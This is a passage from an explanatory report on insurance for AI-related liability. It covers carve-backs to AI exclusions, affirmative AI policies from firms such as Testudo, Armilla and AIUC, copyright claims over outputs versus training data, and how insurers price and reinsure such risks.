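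The retailer instead needs an exception, which lawyers call a carve-back. It could accept the exclusion for injuries caused by faulty AI advice but ask the insurer to keep covering copyright claims over the retailer's own advertisements. If the insurer uses ISO's forms, the retailer could also ask it to leave off CG 40 47 and CG 40 48. Dubose and Van Houten, who represent policyholders, point out that insurance terms are often negotiable, and that the result depends partly on how much the insurer values the customer and how large the requested change is. A single shop has little bargaining power with a large insurer, so it may do better to have its broker get quotes from others. Dubose and Van Houten also advise companies to examine any refusal carefully.

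The developer's terms need the same attention, and they can change with little notice. In June 2026 Microsoft removed Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots, from the products under its copyright commitment without announcing it, according to SAMexpert. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes the August revision only as "Clarified Covered Product language". A Microsoft customer normally keeps the same terms until its subscription renews, when it can lose an indemnity just as it can lose insurance. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. A deployer that saves a dated copy of the terms, its filter settings and its test reports will find it much easier to prove a claim two years later.

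Finally, a deployer should check what its own contracts require. Clients often require suppliers to carry general liability and E&O insurance with a minimum limit, and some contracts specify what the policies must cover. A new AI exclusion could put a supplier in breach of such a contract without anyone noticing, because the certificate suppliers usually send as proof of insurance lists policies and limits but few exclusions. If the exclusion then left a claim uncovered, the client could sue the supplier for the money the insurance should have paid. A supplier that learns of the exclusion at renewal can still ask the client to change the contract or the insurer to remove the exclusion.

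## Can the missing cover be bought elsewhere?

A company that uses AI can generally buy back the copyright cover that the new exclusions remove, though at extra cost and on narrower terms. A developer can buy very little insurance against lawsuits over training data. Both would look for affirmative AI cover, which is insurance that expressly covers losses caused by AI. Fenwick describes such products as early-stage and not yet widely adopted.

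### The policies on sale

Testudo, a start-up coverholder at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, sells policies on behalf of Apollo, Atrium and QBE, the insurers that pay the claims. Atrium says the maximum limit is $9.25 million per customer. American companies with revenue of up to $10 billion can buy the policy if they use generative AI but don't sell AI products, according to *Generative AI Liability Insurance*, a page by the broker Founder Shield.

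Armilla, another Lloyd's coverholder, sells to both developers and deployers. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex as its backers. In March 2026, HSB, a specialty insurer that is part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI cover for small and medium-sized businesses. Other insurers add this cover to their own policies, and HSB doesn't sell it directly.

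AIUC insures AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Its first policy, for the voice AI company ElevenLabs, is backed by traditional insurers and covers leaked data and financial losses from false answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). CFC added AI wording to its media policy on 30 July 2026. Insurance Journal reported that the policy can still pay for intellectual property claims when AI helped create the content.

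| Seller | Who bears the risk | Who can buy | Maximum limit | Copyright claims over outputs | Copyright claims over training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testudo | Apollo, Atrium and QBE | Deployers | $9.25 million | Yes | No |
| HSB | Partner insurers, probably with reinsurance from HSB | Small and medium-sized businesses | Not in its announcement | Yes | Unlikely |
| Armilla | Chaucer, AXIS and Convex | Developers and deployers | $25 million, and $5 million per model | Not named | Not named |
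| AIUC | Traditional insurers | Companies with AI agents, including developers | Reportedly $50 million | Reportedly yes | Not named |
| CFC (media policy) | Mainly Lloyd's insurers | Media, publishing and marketing companies | Not in its announcement | Yes | Unlikely |

The entries for AIUC are the least certain because the $50 million limit and the intellectual property cover come from a website, AI Standard of Care. A buyer should check both with AIUC.

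Armilla lists defamation, breach of confidentiality and disclosure of trade secrets among the claims it covers over a model's outputs, but not copyright infringement. Its policy may still cover some copyright claims, because Armilla (2026) announced in January that it now includes traditional general liability cover, which could extend to infringement in advertisements. A customer who wants copyright cover should ask for it in writing.

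A company also needs at least five models to reach Armilla's $25 million limit, so a start-up with a single chatbot could get no more than $5 million of cover.

PYMNTS also lists Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker among the firms selling separate AI liability policies. Annual premiums across the market range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

Other new products mostly cover losses unrelated to copyright. *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026) describes two additions to Beazley's cyber insurance, one that pays when a company voluntarily shuts down an AI system and one that covers regulatory penalties. Google Cloud's customers can buy insurance that covers service failures, some injuries and property damage, and trade secret losses from malfunctioning AI tools, according to National Law Review. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose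 a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes) lists Munich Re's separate aiSure program among products that mostly cover poor performance, false answers and other errors in a model's output.

### Cover for outputs and cover for training

Testudo's policy suits the furniture retailer whose AI-made advertisement copied a photograph. It covers copyright infringement "caused by AI outputs", in the words of Big "I", and includes a duty to defend. But legal fees reduce the limit, and the policy is claims-made. If the retailer published the advertisement in 2027, dropped the policy in 2028 and received the photographer's claim in 2029, Testudo's insurers would owe nothing. An occurrence CGL policy from 2027 with no AI exclusion would still pay.

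The software company whose writing assistant copied passages from tax guides would have more trouble finding cover. Before Testudo launched, it told Big "I" that it would not yet insure companies that sell AI products, because traditional policies such as tech E&O already cover them. That reasoning doesn't hold for a company whose tech E&O insurer has adopted an exclusion like Berkley's. Armilla does insure companies that sell AI products, but the software company would first have to confirm that Armilla's policy covers copyright.

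The start-up that trained its chatbot on two million news articles has the fewest options. Even if Armilla agreed to cover copyright claims over training, its $5 million limit per model would be a third of 1 percent of the $1.5 billion in minimum damages the start-up could owe. Axa XL's cyber endorsement comes closest to covering training data, but it requires negligence, and the start-up copied the articles on purpose.

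A specialist intellectual property policy might suit the start-up better, since insurers write these policies for infringement suits and don't limit them to suits over advertisements. McGee (2026) reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that CFC added affirmative AI cover to its intellectual property policies in September 2026. A developer should ask whether this cover includes copying for training, and whether CFC would insure a company that publishers are already suing.

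Some claims against deployers involve both training and outputs. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer warns that a company that knowingly generates content with a model trained on unlicensed data "may be found to have created infringing derivative works". A policy for output claims should cover such a suit, because the alleged infringement is in the output, but the insurer could refuse on the ground that the company acted knowingly.

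### Whether admitted insurers have filled the gap

An admitted insurer is licensed by the state. If it fails, a state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims up to a limit. Customers of surplus lines insurers usually don't have that protection, and in many states a broker can turn to those insurers only for cover that admitted insurers won't provide. A small shop typically buys its insurance as a package from an admitted insurer, so it may never see a surplus lines policy like Testudo's.

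In August 2026 Rosanes reported that Trades Coverage had found no admitted product that replaced the cover removed by the AI exclusions. HSB's product is the most likely to have changed that. When HSB announced it in March, the cover was still "pending approval by insurance regulators". By early December, HSB listed it on its website as a current product and gave a copyright claim over AI-generated text and images as an example. HSB didn't name any states that had approved the cover or any insurers that offered it. The listing suggests that at least some regulators have approved the cover, but doesn't prove it.

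Surplus lines insurers still seem to be taking on much of the new business. Justin Camara, who runs CFC's American operations, said in November that AI and the limits of state regulation were pushing more risk into that market (Sellers, 2026, *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*).

### Pricing without a claims history

An insurer normally sets a premium by multiplying how often similar customers make a claim by what the average claim costs, then adding its expenses and a margin for error. With few AI claims so far, it has to estimate both numbers from other evidence.

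Testudo's software scans American court records to find where AI liability is arising, and Insurance Edge's *US News* (2025) shows that it tracks filings by state and the cost of settlements. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the S&P Global reporter Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour. The quote depends on who made the customer's underlying model, what the customer uses it for and what kind of business the customer runs. The model's maker probably matters for copyright partly because an insurer can hope to recover the money it pays on a claim more easily under an indemnity from Microsoft than under one from a start-up.

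Court records are a poor guide to how often a deployer will face a copyright claim, because most of the suits are against developers, which Testudo doesn't insure. They also don't show how many companies used AI without trouble, which an insurer needs to know to work out a rate.

Armilla relies more on testing. Its underwriters review each AI system before setting a price, and its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Thaler (2025) that they can "project out the probability of that model failing". Suppose testers generate 10,000 pictures with the retailer's image generator and find two that closely copy existing photographs. If the retailer publishes 500 such pictures a year, it can expect to publish a copy about once every ten years. If one copy in five leads to a claim, and each claim costs $60,000, claims will cost an average of $1,200 a year.

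The testers can measure the first of those numbers but not the other two. If photographers started using AI to search the web for copies and found all of them, the average cost would rise to $6,000 even if the model didn't change. Testing therefore works better for errors that a customer is bound to notice, such as a loan model approving the wrong applicants. A developer's insurer also can't learn from testing whether a court will consider training fair use.

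Insurers can reduce the risk by requiring safeguards before they sell a policy. AIUC has written a standard with 50 requirements for AI agents, and its cofounder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make customers take steps to get certified. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* mentions simpler checks, such as whether a company has rules for using AI, limits access to its data and trains its staff. For copyright, an insurer could reasonably require the filters that developers' indemnities already require. Testudo promised to avoid lengthy audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but leaves the company more exposed to customers who know they are careless.

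Low limits protect insurers from their own pricing mistakes. Testudo raised its limit to $9.25 million by bringing in Atrium and QBE alongside Apollo. If the three shared each policy equally, each would risk at most about $3.1 million on one customer.

A limit per customer does little to protect an insurer from many claims at once, so insurers also buy reinsurance. Suppose an insurer sells 200 policies with $5 million limits and buys reinsurance for its total losses between $50 million and $150 million a year. If a fault in a popular AI model led to 60 claims for the full limit, the losses would be $300 million. The reinsurer would pay $100 million and the insurer would pay the other $200 million.

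### The comparison with cyber insurance

The main reason to expect a proper market in AI insurance is insurers' experience with "silent cyber", the hacking losses that ordinary policies once covered. Insurers spent several years adding exclusions or confirming cover, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*. A 2019 bulletin from Lloyd's sped this up by requiring insurers to state clearly whether each policy covered cyber losses. The research firm GlobalData put the global cyber insurance market at $22.2 billion in 2025 and, Rosanes reports, expects it to reach $35.4 billion by 2030.

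AI insurance resembles early cyber insurance, with new exclusions, specialist start-ups and low limits. But Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard CGL policy. Many insurers filed their AI exclusions before a comparable market for AI cover existed.

Demand for separate policies is also less certain. Lewin-Smith predicted in 2025 that 95 percent of insurers would adopt ISO's AI exclusions immediately, but RAND found in September 2026 that most were still silent on AI. A retailer that can find a CGL policy with no AI exclusion has little reason to pay for a second one.

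AI losses are harder to separate from other losses than cyber losses were. A stolen customer database is a recognizable kind of loss, but a copied photograph leads to the same lawsuit whether a person or a model copied it. If a retailer's designer copies a photograph that a chatbot recommended, the retailer's CGL insurer could say that the infringement arose out of generative AI and is excluded. Its AI insurer could say that a person did the copying, so an AI output did not cause the infringement, and the retailer could be left without cover under either policy.

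Chaucer and Armilla have tried to prevent such disputes with a joint product called Vanguard AI. Armilla (2026) explains that Chaucer provides the cyber and tech E&O cover, Armilla provides the AI cover with its own limit, and the two companies agree in advance how to divide a claim that involves both covers. The arrangement works only when a customer buys all the policies together, and the product does not include the retailer's CGL policy.

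The comparison with cyber insurance may still hold in the long run for claims over outputs. Photographers will sue different deployers over different pictures at different times, so insurers can learn from each year's claims and adjust their prices.

For claims over training, one fair use ruling could change the odds for every developer at once. The insurer with a $15 million share in each of five developers' towers could lose $75 million. If each developer had a 30 percent chance of losing its case and the cases were independent, the chance of losing the full amount would be about 1 in 400. It would rise to 30 percent if one Supreme Court ruling decided all five cases.

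The cases would not be perfectly linked, because developers got their data in different ways and an appeals court binds only the courts in its region. Cyber insurers also face attacks that hit thousands of customers through the same software. But companies can install a fix and stop the next attack, whereas a developer can't undo copying it has already done.

A ruling might also leave insurers with little to sell. If the Supreme Court held that training is fair use, developers would need much less cover for it. If the Court held that training is infringement, developers would owe money for past copying, and no insurer would cover a debt it already knew about. Insurers could still cover later mistakes, such as a developer training on articles its license did not include. That risk would be much smaller than the one developers face now, and much easier to price.
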